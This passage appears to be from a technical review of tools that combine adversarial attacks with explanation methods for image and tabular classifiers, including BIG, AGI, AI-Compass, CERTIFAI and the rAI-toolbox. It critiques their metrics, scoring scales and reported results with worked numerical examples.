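Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and a poor one can distort the result. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the network recognised a dog by its black coat. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, propose using the closest adversarial example as the baseline. They call the method boundary-based integrated gradients, or BIG:

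$$BIG(x) = IG(x;\,x'),\qquad x' = \text{the nearest input with a different predicted label}$$

The attributions then account for the difference between the image and the nearest point where the network's prediction changes. Finding that point exactly is NP-hard, so Wang and colleagues run PGD, AutoPGD (called APGD in AttackBench) and the Carlini–Wagner attack, then use the closest adversarial example that any of them finds within a time limit.

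Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, had a similar idea but follow the attack's own path instead of a straight line. Their method, AGI, explains what distinguishes the predicted class from each of a set of other classes:

1. Pick a false class, such as "polecat" for a photograph of a koala.
2. Compute the gradient of the polecat score and take a small step along its sign, as PGD does.
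3. Compute the gradient of the koala score and record how much each pixel's change in this step lowered that score.
4. Repeat until the network predicts "polecat" or the search reaches its limit, 20 steps in the version that Pan and colleagues timed.
5. Do the same for other false classes and add up the results.

ImageNet has 999 false classes for every image, so Pan and colleagues sample 20. Processing one image took about 15 seconds on a 2016 graphics card, though they say that running the classes in parallel would cut this to under a second. The map for each false class can differ. In the koala photograph, the map highlights only the animal when the alternative is "toilet tissue", but also part of the tree trunk when it is "polecat". They suggest that this is because koalas, unlike polecats, live in trees.

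The choice between these methods matters even for a linear model. With the earlier weights (3, 4) and input (2, 1), the total is 10. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6), so BIG multiplies the weights by the differences 1.2 and 1.6. AGI reaches the boundary by moving both inputs by 10/7.

| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| BIG | 3.6 | 6.4 |
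| AGI (with very small steps) | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Every row adds up to 10, so all three methods satisfy completeness, but they rank the inputs differently. With a zero baseline, the first input scores higher because its value is larger. With BIG and AGI, the size of the inputs has no effect here, and the second scores higher because the model is more sensitive to it. That ranking is reasonable for showing how someone could change the prediction, but odd for explaining what this particular input contributed.

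*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), a later paper from the two people who led AI-Compass, argues that such baselines remove the ambiguity of picking one for each task, because an adversarial example is well defined for a given network. This is partly true. Users no longer have to choose between black and grey, but they still have to choose the attack and the distance measure, and in the table above that choice changes the first input's score from 3.6 to 4.3.

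### How good BIG and AGI are

Wang and colleagues' geometric argument for BIG also bears on why robust networks have cleaner gradients. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, so the gradient at an image describes only that image's region. The nearest decision boundary may lie in another region with a different gradient. If the gradient can change only slowly around the image, it must be close to the gradient at the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that the two gradients differ by at most the distance to the boundary times a constant that limits how fast the gradient changes.

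Wang and colleagues then measured this gap for ResNet50 networks. On ImageNet, the average distance between the integrated gradients map and the BIG map was 17.07 for the ordinary network and between 0.69 and 1.74 for three adversarially trained ones. The distance fell, as expected, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so they can't have scaled the maps to length 1. Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, which would bring the maps closer together even if their directions differed just as much.

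Wang and colleagues evaluated the attribution maps on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with a box drawn around the object. On the ordinary network, the share of the attribution that fell inside the box was 0.54 for BIG, 0.50 for integrated gradients and 0.48 for AGI. SmoothGrad scored slightly higher than all three, at 0.55. BIG's clearest advantage was in the share of attributions inside the box that were positive, which was 0.87, against 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.58 for AGI. They introduced that measure themselves, and it assumes that everything in the box should count in favour of the label. They admit that many boxes are too large or miss part of the object.

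Pan and colleagues used insertion and deletion scores instead, on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Score | Network | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | AGI, 1 false class | AGI, 20 false classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | InceptionV3 | 0.294 | 0.537 | 0.408 | 0.561 |
| Insertion | ResNet152 | 0.262 | 0.407 | 0.405 | 0.503 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | InceptionV3 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
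| Deletion | ResNet152 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score on both networks, and adding classes improves insertion but worsens deletion. Pan and colleagues rely on insertion because all the deletion scores are small. They argue that very small deletion scores are less informative, since blacking out a few pixels can act like an adversarial attack. That is a fair reason to distrust deletion, but it is less convincing because AGI scored worst on that metric.

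A tester can run BIG without a unified tool by finding the adversarial example with Foolbox and using it as the baseline in Captum's version of integrated gradients, which accepts any image as a baseline. AGI needs two gradients at every step of the attack, which a short loop around ART's `class_gradient` could compute.

BIG and AGI complicate a tool that compares models, because their explanations depend on the attack. If the attack fails because the network is robust, BIG has no baseline, and AGI stops at its step limit without crossing a boundary. A bug in the attack, like those AttackBench found in several libraries, would also spoil the explanations. An average "interpretability" score that includes these methods therefore partly depends on how easy the network is to attack.

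### Attack results for ResNet-50 and VGG-16

In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, white-box attacks succeeded on average 92.77% of the time against ResNet-50 and 91.39% against VGG-16. VGG-16 looks slightly more robust, but I don't think a developer should choose between the models on this evidence.

 

Both networks fail on more than 90% of attacked images, so the test can show little difference in their robustness. A developer would learn more from a smaller perturbation limit or Foolbox's average of the smallest successful perturbations.

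Averaging over attacks also understates the danger. Suppose one attack fools a network on the first nine of ten images and another fools it on the last nine. Each succeeds 90% of the time, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all ten. The useful figure for a security test is the share of images on which at least one attack works. Two networks with averages of 92.77% and 91.39% could easily have the same share.

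The transfer results are harder to use because the ranking of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 depends on how the reader interprets the table's rows. In a made-up example, attacks computed on network A fool network B 60% of the time, and attacks computed on B fool A 30%.

| Row | Success rate | If rows are sources | If rows are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Attacks from A fool B, so B is weak | Attacks from B fool A, so A is weak |
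| B | 30% | Attacks from B seldom fool A, so A is strong | Attacks from A seldom fool B, so B is strong |

The same two numbers support opposite conclusions depending on how the table's rows are read. It is more likely that each row names the network used to compute the attacks, because Zhu and colleagues label the rows "Source Model" in a later table with the same layout. If so, a row's average measures how well attacks computed on that network transfer to others, and the network's column shows how robust it is itself.

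### Which network is easier to interpret

For each network, Zhu and colleagues average the insertion and deletion scores across the attribution methods. They interpret the results as favoring ResNet-50.

| Mean score | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.1872 | 0.1451 | ResNet-50 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0321 | 0.0249 | VGG-16 |

ResNet-50 wins on insertion only. On deletion, VGG-16 does better, contrary to what the text says.

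VGG-16's insertion and deletion scores are 77.5% and 77.6% of ResNet-50's, respectively. This is very close to what we would expect if the two networks' explanations were equally good and VGG-16 gave probabilities about 22% lower throughout. Two averages can't prove this, but a tester could check by dividing each curve by the network's probability for the full image before computing the area. If the gap between the networks disappeared, there would be no difference left to attribute to interpretability.

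The choice of attribution method also makes much more difference than the choice of network. On ResNet-50, insertion scores ranged from 0.0889 for the worst method to 0.3881 for the best, a spread about seven times the gap of 0.0421 between the two networks. The gap could still be meaningful, since every method could score a little higher on ResNet-50, but the averages depend heavily on which methods the developers included. For a user who will see only one kind of heat map, comparing the networks on that method is more informative than comparing their averages.

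### Why removing pixels also tests robustness

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training set. If the network's confidence collapses, deletion can't show whether the missing pixels were important or the network is just bad at handling images with blacked-out regions.

A hypothetical network that loses all confidence as soon as any tenth of the image goes black would get an excellent deletion score from any heat map, even a random one, whereas a network that keeps its prediction until the object itself is covered would not. Insertion instead favours a network that can recognise an object from fragments. ResNet-50's higher scores on both could therefore also mean that it copes better with incomplete images, which is a kind of robustness. A tool that plots robustness and interpretability as separate results may be partly measuring the same property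 twice.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposed a way around this called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Blacked-out pixels are not unfamiliar to the new network, because it was trained on images that contain them. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels must have carried information that the network can't get from the remaining ones.

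The retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues train five networks for each attribution method at each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) describes a smaller version, with three runs for each of eight methods at each of five levels. That still comes to 120 training runs, too many for ImageNet, so the experiment used CIFAR10.

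A more basic objection, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, is that deletion measures one particular network, while ROAR measures a series of new ones and reveals more about which features of the dataset are useful. That is little help to an auditor who has to report on a bank's existing model. ROAR can also mislead when two features carry the same signal, because accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even though the original network may have used only one of them.

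Smooth heat maps also seem to have an advantage. In the CIFAR10 test of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did well, but accuracy didn't fall for integrated gradients until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM's maps are blurry, so the test removes whole patches. With integrated gradients, it tends to remove scattered pixels, which a retrained network can probably fill in from their neighbours. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, its results rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, the metric that Bhusal and colleagues used to compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones.

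### Perfect explanations with different scores

These scores wouldn't be comparable between models even without unfamiliar inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that each take four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and their weights are the exact attributions.

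To compute comprehensiveness, the tester removes the inputs one at a time, from most to least important, and averages the total fall in the output after each removal. For the first model, the output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second, it falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a higher faithfulness score because its model relies on fewer inputs.

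Redundancy has a similar effect. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs either of two inputs with one that needs both:

$$f_3 = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4),\qquad f_4 = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The highest possible comprehensiveness of an explanation is 0.6 for $f_3$ and 0.925 for $f_4$. Removing $x_1$ alone doesn't change $f_3$'s output, because $x_2$ is still there, but it eliminates most of $f_4$'s. So the model that better withstands missing inputs has the lower maximum score. Someone who compared the models using separate robustness and interpretability scores might conclude that the two properties trade off, when the metric created the trade-off.

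Edin and colleagues' remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the inputs could get on a given model and input, and to report where the explanation falls between them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

In tests on twelve language models, this correction could change which model's explanations ranked as most faithful. Eleven studies at leading conferences had compared models without it.

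AI-Compass would benefit from the same correction, though it requires a lot of computation for images. Trying every ordering is impractical beyond about a dozen features. Edin and colleagues' faster search keeps only the few most promising orderings at each step, usually five. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels, so this search would take roughly 2.6 million predictions for each of the two limits. Grouping the pixels into 64 squares would reduce this to about 10,000, which is feasible for a sample of images.

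### Pruning as a test

The pruning test is the most original part of AI-Compass, and the part that comes closest to Zhu and colleagues' goal of relating robustness, interpretability and neurons to one another. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Estimate how important each neuron is, using training data.
2. Remove the least important ones.
3. Repeat the attacks and the attributions on the smaller network.
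4. Compare the results with those for the original.

A network and its pruned copy differ only in the neurons removed and any retraining afterwards, so comparing them is a better experiment than comparing ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which differ in almost everything. If the pruned copy were just as accurate on ordinary images but attacks on it succeeded much more often, the removed neurons would have mattered mainly for robustness, which neither an attack nor a heat map alone would show.

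The results need several checks before they can support so strong a conclusion. The tester has to compute new attacks on the pruned network, since old adversarial examples may fail only because the gradients have changed. Removing the same number of neurons at random would show whether the choice of neurons matters. Pruning can also make a network less confident, which would lower both its insertion and deletion scores. A higher insertion score with a lower deletion score would be better evidence that the explanations had improved.

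When Zhu and colleagues discuss the pruned networks, they reverse their interpretability ranking of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Pruning may have changed how well the attributions work. But the original ranking depended on which score was used, so the reversal could just as well mean that there was never a stable difference between the two networks.

Pruning can also explain a single prediction. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* prunes the network separately for each input, and this method was among the best in the paper's ROAR test. AI-Compass prunes the network once and measures the overall effect, so it can't show which neurons mattered for a particular photograph.

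### Putting the results on one scale

AI-Compass converts its results to a five-point scale for the radar chart, which is meant to help users choose a model. ResNet-50 has the best insertion result, so it gets 5, and VGG-16 gets 3.88 in proportion to its own result.

Deletion scores, where lower is better, can be converted to this scale in more than one way. If the lowest score gets 5 and the ratio is inverted, VGG-16 gets 5 and ResNet-50 gets 3.88. The average of insertion and deletion is then 4.44 for both networks, to two decimal places. If the deletion scores are first subtracted from 1, ResNet-50 gets 4.96 instead of 3.88 and wins easily, even though the underlying scores are the same.

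The attack results have the same problem. Scaling the success rates directly gives the two models almost the same score, 5 for VGG-16 and 4.93 for ResNet-50. Scaling the share of images on which the attacks failed, 8.61% for VGG-16 and 7.23% for ResNet-50, lowers ResNet-50's score to 4.20.

Marking each network against the best one in the group has another odd consequence, which is that adding a poor candidate can change the winner. Here is a made-up example with two measures, both better when higher:

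| Network | Share surviving attack | Insertion | Total for A and B alone | Total with C included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.19 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.38 | – | 5.5 |

B ranks above A until C is added to the comparison. C ranks last, but its high insertion score lowers the others' marks on that measure, and B's mark falls more than A's.

Radar charts add another problem because people tend to judge them by the area of the shape, which depends on the order of the axes. On a chart with four axes, scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 enclose an area of 18, but the same scores in the order 5, 1, 5 and 1 enclose 10.

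A developer would do better to set a minimum standard for each property that matters and compare the original numbers. For example, a hospital might require that attacks within a stated limit succeed on no more than a certain share of scans, then choose among the networks that pass. But few explanation scores come with such a standard.

### PyTorch 1.11 and later use

Zhu and colleagues built AI-Compass on PyTorch 1.11, which was released in March 2022, more than two years before they published. Their complaint that InterpretDL and NeuronFair depend on specific frameworks also applies to AI-Compass. A team with TensorFlow models would probably have to convert them first, and a team with recent PyTorch models might have to update the tool's code.

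Zhu and colleagues posted the paper on 9 November 2024 and had not revised it a year later. They write that they have released the code, but it is hard to find, and there is no obvious sign that anyone outside the group has used it. Independent researchers could run AI-Compass on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with little compute to settle the direction of the transfer table and check whether VGG-16's lower confidence explains both of its interpretability scores.

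## CERTIFAI and the rAI-toolbox, one search used for both tests

AI-Compass puts attacks and explanations in one package but computes most of them separately. CERTIFAI and the rAI-toolbox each use one search for both. CERTIFAI looks for the smallest change to an input that changes the model's prediction, and uses the result to explain the prediction and to measure robustness and fairness. The rAI-toolbox uses the same gradient search to fool image classifiers and to generate pictures of what they have learned.

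### The nearest input with a different prediction

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, start from counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is an input close to the original that gets a different prediction. It might show a refused borrower that the lender's model would have approved the loan if the borrower had earned $5,000 more. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a distance measure $d$, CERTIFAI looks for the input $c$ that solves

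$$\min_{c}\; d(x,c)\quad\text{such that } f(c)\neq f(x)$$

This is also the minimum-distance definition of an adversarial example. CERTIFAI solves it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many generations:

1. Generate random inputs and keep those whose prediction differs from the original's.
2. Give each candidate a fitness of $1/d(x,c)$, so that closer candidates score higher, and select the fittest.
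3. Change some feature values at random in about a fifth of them (mutation).
4. Swap some feature values between candidates in about half of them (crossover).
5. Discard any candidate that now gets the original prediction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of generations and return the closest candidate.

CERTIFAI starts among inputs that already have a different prediction and works back towards the original input, whereas PGD starts at the original and moves away until the prediction changes. CERTIFAI needs no gradients, so it can test decision trees as well as neural networks. In the 2020 conference version, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh add a commercial reason for using only the model's outputs, since a company may have to comply with regulations but not want to reveal its model's internals.

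For tabular data, CERTIFAI calculates distance by dividing each numerical change by the feature's typical spread and adding up the results. A category, such as job type, counts as either changed or unchanged. For images, the distance is 1/SSIM, where SSIM is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

Users can hold constant features that nobody can change, such as race, and set a range for others. They can also ask for several counterfactuals. CERTIFAI returned two for one person in the census data whose predicted income was $50,000 or less. The prediction would change if the person had a bachelor's degree and a managerial job, or if they worked 70 hours a week instead of 50 and moved from local government to a private employer.

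### An explanation, a robustness score and a fairness measure

A made-up lender uses a model that doubles the applicant's income, adds their savings (both in thousands of dollars) and approves the loan if the total is at least 100. The typical spread is 10 for income and 5 for savings.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Total | Decision | Nearest counterfactual | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
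| Man 1 | 40 | 10 | 90 | Refused | Income up by 5 | 0.5 |
| Woman 1 | 30 | 20 | 80 | Refused | Income up by 10 | 1.0 |
| Man 2 | 53 | 4 | 110 | Approved | Income down by just over 5 | 0.5 |
| Woman 2 | 55 | 10 | 120 | Approved | Income down by just over 10 | 1.0 |

Man 1 could also get the loan by saving another 10, but that change has a distance of 2, so the search selects the change in income. His explanation is that $5,000 more income would have been enough. Anyone who can query the model can check this with a single prediction, which is an advantage over a heat map.

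The robustness score, CERScore, is the average distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual $c^*$:

$$\text{CERScore}=\mathbb{E}_x\,[d(x,c^*)]$$

The lender's score is 0.75. To compare models trained on different data, Sharma and colleagues divide a model's score by the average distance between two inputs of the same class, weighted by how common each class is. The lender's two refused applicants are 3 apart and the two approved ones are 1.4 apart, so the average is 2.2 and the normalised score is 0.75/2.2, or about 0.34.

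For fairness, they average the same distances within a group $g$ and call the result the burden:

$$\text{Burden}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in g}\,[d(x,c^*)]$$

Among the refused applicants, the burden is 0.5 for men and 1.0 for women. In the census data, it was highest for Black people and those in the category "Other".

Using one distance for everything exposes a conflict that could easily be missed with two separate tools. If woman 1 needed another $20,000 instead of $10,000, the lender's CERScore would rise from 0.75 to 1. The model would count as more robust because a refused applicant was further from getting a loan. A bank might reasonably want approvals to be hard to overturn and refused applications to be close to approval, but a single average can't show whether it has achieved this. Reporting separate averages for approvals and refusals would help.

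A group's burden also depends on which people are included in the average. Sharma and colleagues describe burden as a weighted version of the share of a group that gets the bad outcome, but in their census experiment they include only people who got that outcome. Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 people in one group, each at a distance of 0.5, and 10 of 100 in another, each at a distance of 1. If only refused people are included, the first group's burden is 0.5 and the second's is 1. If approved people are included and count as zero, the first group's burden is 0.45 and the second's is 0.1.

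A difference in burden also doesn't show that the model uses race, because the groups may differ in education or working hours. NeuronFair avoids this problem by comparing records that differ only in the protected attribute. CERTIFAI comes closer to this comparison when it tests individuals, running the search once with race fixed and once with race free to change. For one person, the fitness rose from 0.63 to 0.87, which means that the distance fell from 1.59 to 1.15. For another, the fitness stayed at 0.81. A large fall in distance is good evidence that race affects the prediction, but the search is random, so a tester should repeat both runs to see how much the distance varies by chance.

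### Why the two tests need different constraints

The best argument against using one counterfactual for both tests comes from Sharma and colleagues' own diabetes example. They trained a network to predict diabetes risk from eight features and searched for counterfactuals with and without constraints.

| Person at high predicted risk | Change found with constraints | Change found without constraints |
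|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glucose from 115 to 71 | Body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1 |
| 2 | Glucose from 168 to 89 | Age from 34 to 44 |

(They describe the first person's change in glucose as 34, but it is 44.)

A body mass index of 10.1 is useless as advice, because hardly anyone could survive it. But it may be a valid robustness result, since an attacker who can edit the record can enter any number the system accepts. The constraints should therefore describe what a patient can change when the search is for advice, and what an attacker can change when it tests robustness. The same software can run both searches, but it has to run them separately, and the distances will differ.

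Sharma and colleagues reject the second person's result because people can't change their age. It is also surprising that being ten years older would remove the predicted risk. The search may have found a quirk of the network, as adversarial attacks do. The explanation is correct about the model but would be a poor guide to diabetes.

The networks themselves may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues report 99.2% accuracy on the census data, where good models usually reach about 87%. For diabetes they report 99.6% on a fifth of 768 records, or about 154 people. One mistake would lower the accuracy to 99.4%, so either the figure is an average over several splits of the data or the test included training records. A network that has memorised its training records can have a very irregular decision boundary, with strange counterfactuals close to the original inputs.

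For images, the nearest counterfactual often explains nothing. Sharma and colleagues show ten handwritten digits that CERTIFAI altered until a network misclassified them. The altered digits look almost the same as the originals, so they are good adversarial examples, but a person looking at one can't see why the label changed. To make the change more informative, *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) adds a penalty called a perceptual loss to the search. The change is still invisible in the image, but it concentrates on the object rather than the background, so a plot of the change shows which region mattered.

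CERTIFAI can also count how often each feature changes across many counterfactuals. For diabetes, body mass index and glucose changed most often, and Sharma and colleagues note that XGBoost, a library for combining decision trees, gave a similar ranking. This agreement is some evidence that the two features predict diabetes, but only weak evidence that CERTIFAI's ranking is faithful to the neural network, because XGBoost ranks features for its own model.

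### CERScore compared with CLEVER

Sharma and colleagues tested CERScore on three ImageNet networks. They took 50 images from each of 100 classes and, for each one, searched for the nearest image that the network assigned to the original's second most likely class. They then compared the results with CLEVER scores, which need gradients.

| Network | CERScore | 95% confidence interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
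| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

Both scores rank the networks in the same order, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that CERScore performs about as well as methods with access to a model's internals. With only three networks, two unrelated scores would produce the same order one time in six. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 also overlap, so their order is uncertain.

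Inception-v3's lead may come from very few images. The distance is 1/SSIM, which has a minimum of 1 for identical images and grows without limit as the similarity approaches zero. Inception-v3's average is only 0.17 above that minimum, but its interval is wide for 5,000 images and implies a standard deviation of almost 3, so a few distances must be very large. For example, 4,983 images at a distance of 1 and 17 at a distance of 50 would give the same average and interval. A median would show whether Inception-v3 is more robust on a typical image.

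CLEVER is also an imperfect standard, because it relies on an estimate. It divides the gap between the scores of the top class and a rival class by the steepest slope of that gap near the image. If the gap is 10 and the slope is never more than 5, the label can't change within a distance of 2. Nobody can check the slope at every point near an image, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates the maximum from the gradients at 512,000 random points for each image and rival class.

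That estimate doesn't always separate the three networks. In the original CLEVER experiments, the average max-norm score against the second most likely class was 0.001 for all three. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.010 on Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 but 0.006 on MobileNet. This makes MobileNet the least robust of the three, whereas CERScore ranks ResNet-50 last.

CLEVER can also overestimate robustness without warning. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a network that rounds every input pixel to one of a fixed set of levels, so its output changes in tiny steps and is flat almost everywhere else. The sampled gradients are all zero, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust, although the rounding has barely changed its behaviour. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) responds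 by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This helps a tester who knows which step makes the gradient zero.

CERTIFAI avoids the problem because it uses no gradients. But Goodfellow also describes a weakness that CERTIFAI shares with ordinary attacks. An attack shows only that the smallest successful change is no larger than the one it found. If the genetic algorithm searches badly, the distances it finds are larger and the model looks more robust than it is. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that CERTIFAI may miss the nearest counterfactual, and argued that any practical method for arbitrary models would have the same limitation.

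The search also requires many predictions. For each handwritten digit, Sharma and colleagues used a population of 30,000 and 1,000 generations, or up to 30 million predictions. AttackBench, by comparison, allowed gradient attacks 2,000 passes per image. Small tables require fewer predictions. The diabetes search took at most 150,000 per person (500 candidates and 300 generations), which is feasible on a tester's own computer but might be slow or costly through a paid web service.

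The claim that CERScore was the first robustness score for black-box models is doubtful. Foolbox had defined the same average distance in 2017, and it included attacks that needed only predictions. CERTIFAI is more original in using these distances for explanations and fairness too.

### Certifai as a product

CognitiveScale, the company where two of the three researchers worked, turned the method into a commercial product called Cortex Certifai. In *Certifai*, Henderson, Sharma and colleagues describe a version that accepts only tabular data and queries the model over the web protocol HTTP, so the model can use any programming language and framework. This solves the framework problem more completely than ART's wrapper does, but only for tests that need nothing except predictions.

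The product adds an explainability score, which is higher when counterfactuals change fewer features. In the loan example, every counterfactual changes one feature, so the model would score well. The score measures how short the explanations are, but a short explanation can still be useless, such as a counterfactual with a body mass index of 10.1. Certifai then combines explainability, robustness, fairness and performance into a weighted average called a trust score. Users can change the weights, but high accuracy can still offset poor fairness, as on AI-Compass's radar chart.

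Tecnotree, which supplies software to telecoms companies, bought CognitiveScale (Gunderson Dettmer, *AI Engineering Platform CognitiveScale Acquired by TecnoTree*). The sale was completed in December 2022 (GlobeNewswire, *Latest News and Press Releases*). An independent open-source version of the CERTIFAI algorithm had nine stars on GitHub and no formal releases about four years after its last update (Ecosyste.ms, *CERTIFAI*).

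### The rAI-toolbox's general search

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US defence department, took almost the opposite approach with its rAI-toolbox. The toolbox needs gradients and supports only PyTorch. Soklaski and colleagues replace the usual added perturbation with any transformation $g_\delta$ that has adjustable settings $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(g_\delta(x)),y\big)$$

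If $g_\delta(x)=x+\delta$, this is an ordinary adversarial attack. The transformation could also rotate the image by an angle $\delta$ or shift its colours. Searching for one $\delta$ that raises the average loss over a dataset gives a universal perturbation, which works on many images. The toolbox can also run adversarial training against the worst transformation.

The solver for these problems repeats four steps:

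1. Apply the current transformation to the image.
2. Run the network and compute the objective.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to $\delta$.
4. Let the optimiser update $\delta$ to lower the objective, and enforce the limit $\Delta$.

A normal PyTorch training loop does the same with weights in place of $\delta$. The toolbox treats the transformation as a small trainable layer in front of the network and freezes the network's weights, so ordinary training code can solve for the perturbation.

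The optimiser always lowers the objective, so a tester who wants to raise the loss negates it first. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *rai_toolbox.perturbations.gradient_ascent* page illustrates this with two inputs, −1 and 2, and a loss equal to the distance from zero. Five steps of 0.1 move the inputs to −1.5 and 2.5 when raising the loss, and to −0.5 and 1.5 when lowering it.

### From adversarial examples to pictures of a concept

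Soklaski and colleagues give two short code listings that call this solver. One makes adversarial examples with PGD, and the other does concept probing, which starts from random noise and searches for an image that the network assigns to a chosen class, such as "burrito".

| Setting | Adversarial attack | Concept probing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | A photograph | Random noise |
| Label | The correct class | Any class the tester chooses |
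| Goal | Raise the loss | Lower the loss |
| Limit on the change | Euclidean length of 1 | Sum of absolute changes of 7,760 |
| Optimiser | Projected gradient | A sparse version of Frank–Wolfe |
| Steps | 10 | 10 |

The sign of the loss is the most obvious difference, but the size of the permitted change matters too. An ImageNet image in these experiments has 150,528 values, the square root of which is about 388. A change with a Euclidean length of 20, spread evenly over all the values, has an absolute sum of 20 × 388, or about 7,760. By this conversion, the limit for concept probing is 20 times the limit for the attack, which is enough to draw something visible.

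*Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions and Probing Learned Concepts* (Roberts and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) introduced the method. It limits the sum of absolute changes to encourage changes in only a few parts of the image, which people find easier to interpret than faint changes everywhere. Under this limit, the standard Frank–Wolfe method changes only the value with the largest gradient at each step, so 30 steps would alter at most 30 of the image's 150,528 values. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis instead change a chosen share of the values with the largest gradients at each step, which takes less than a second per image.

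Roberts and Tsiligkaridis also use the search to explain mistakes. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a sidewinder, a desert snake, as a horned viper. Changing the photograph to make the network more confident in this mistake sharpened the points above the snake's eyes, which suggests that their resemblance to horns had led to the wrong label. Changing it to lower the loss for the correct label strengthened the blotches on the snake's skin. This is a counterfactual like CERTIFAI's, except that Roberts and Tsiligkaridis set the size of the change in advance instead of looking for the smallest one.

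The pictures can show signs of bias in the training data. With a Euclidean limit, the search for "white shark" produced what looked like the bars of a diving cage, perhaps because many training photographs were taken from inside one. In another case, the change that corrected a misclassified image of a mosque added a minaret.

These leads are promising, but they depend on the choice of limit. The sparse search produced an image with the shark's fin and black-and-white body but no cage, so a tester who ran only that version would have missed the possible bias. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis say they did little selection of the images, but they don't test whether the network relies on cages in real photographs. One way to test this would be to edit cages into and out of shark photographs and measure the change in the "white shark" score.

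### Why concept probing uses an adversarially trained network

Both papers use an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for concept probing because the input gradients of such networks tend to follow features that people recognise. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Concept Probing Using Sparse Perturbations* (2023) runs the same search on this network and an ordinary one. The pictures from the adversarially trained network of a black widow spider, a jay and a burrito are much easier to recognise.

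This dependence on adversarial training makes concept probing hard to use as a general test of interpretability. An ordinary network that produces a noisy picture of a burrito may still have learned what burritos look like, since tiny changes unrelated to the food can also raise its "burrito" score. Adversarially training a second network would give clearer pictures, but they would show what that network had learned, and an auditor usually has to explain the model a company uses.

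Adversarial training may not be strictly necessary. Jalwana (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, reports a modified attack that draws recognisable features from networks that were not adversarially trained. It gradually accumulates perturbations and uses the model to refine them. Some of the resulting picture may therefore come from the search rather than the network. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help check this, since any recognisable features would then have to come from the search.

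### Supporting one framework or several

Soklaski and colleagues chose to support only PyTorch. They argue that the methods in multi-framework libraries such as Foolbox and ART often start as research code written for a particular dataset, which breaks easily in other settings. They also argue that supporting several frameworks makes the code hard to extend and combine with other software.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *On Data Perturbations* uses code to argue for the rAI-toolbox's modular design. A typical framework-neutral solver adds the perturbation, computes the gradient and updates the perturbation inside one loop, so anyone who wants to rotate images or use a different optimiser has to write a new loop. In the rAI-toolbox, the tester can make either change by replacing one component. The toolbox also works with PyTorch's own optimisers and with tools for spreading a job over several graphics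 cards.

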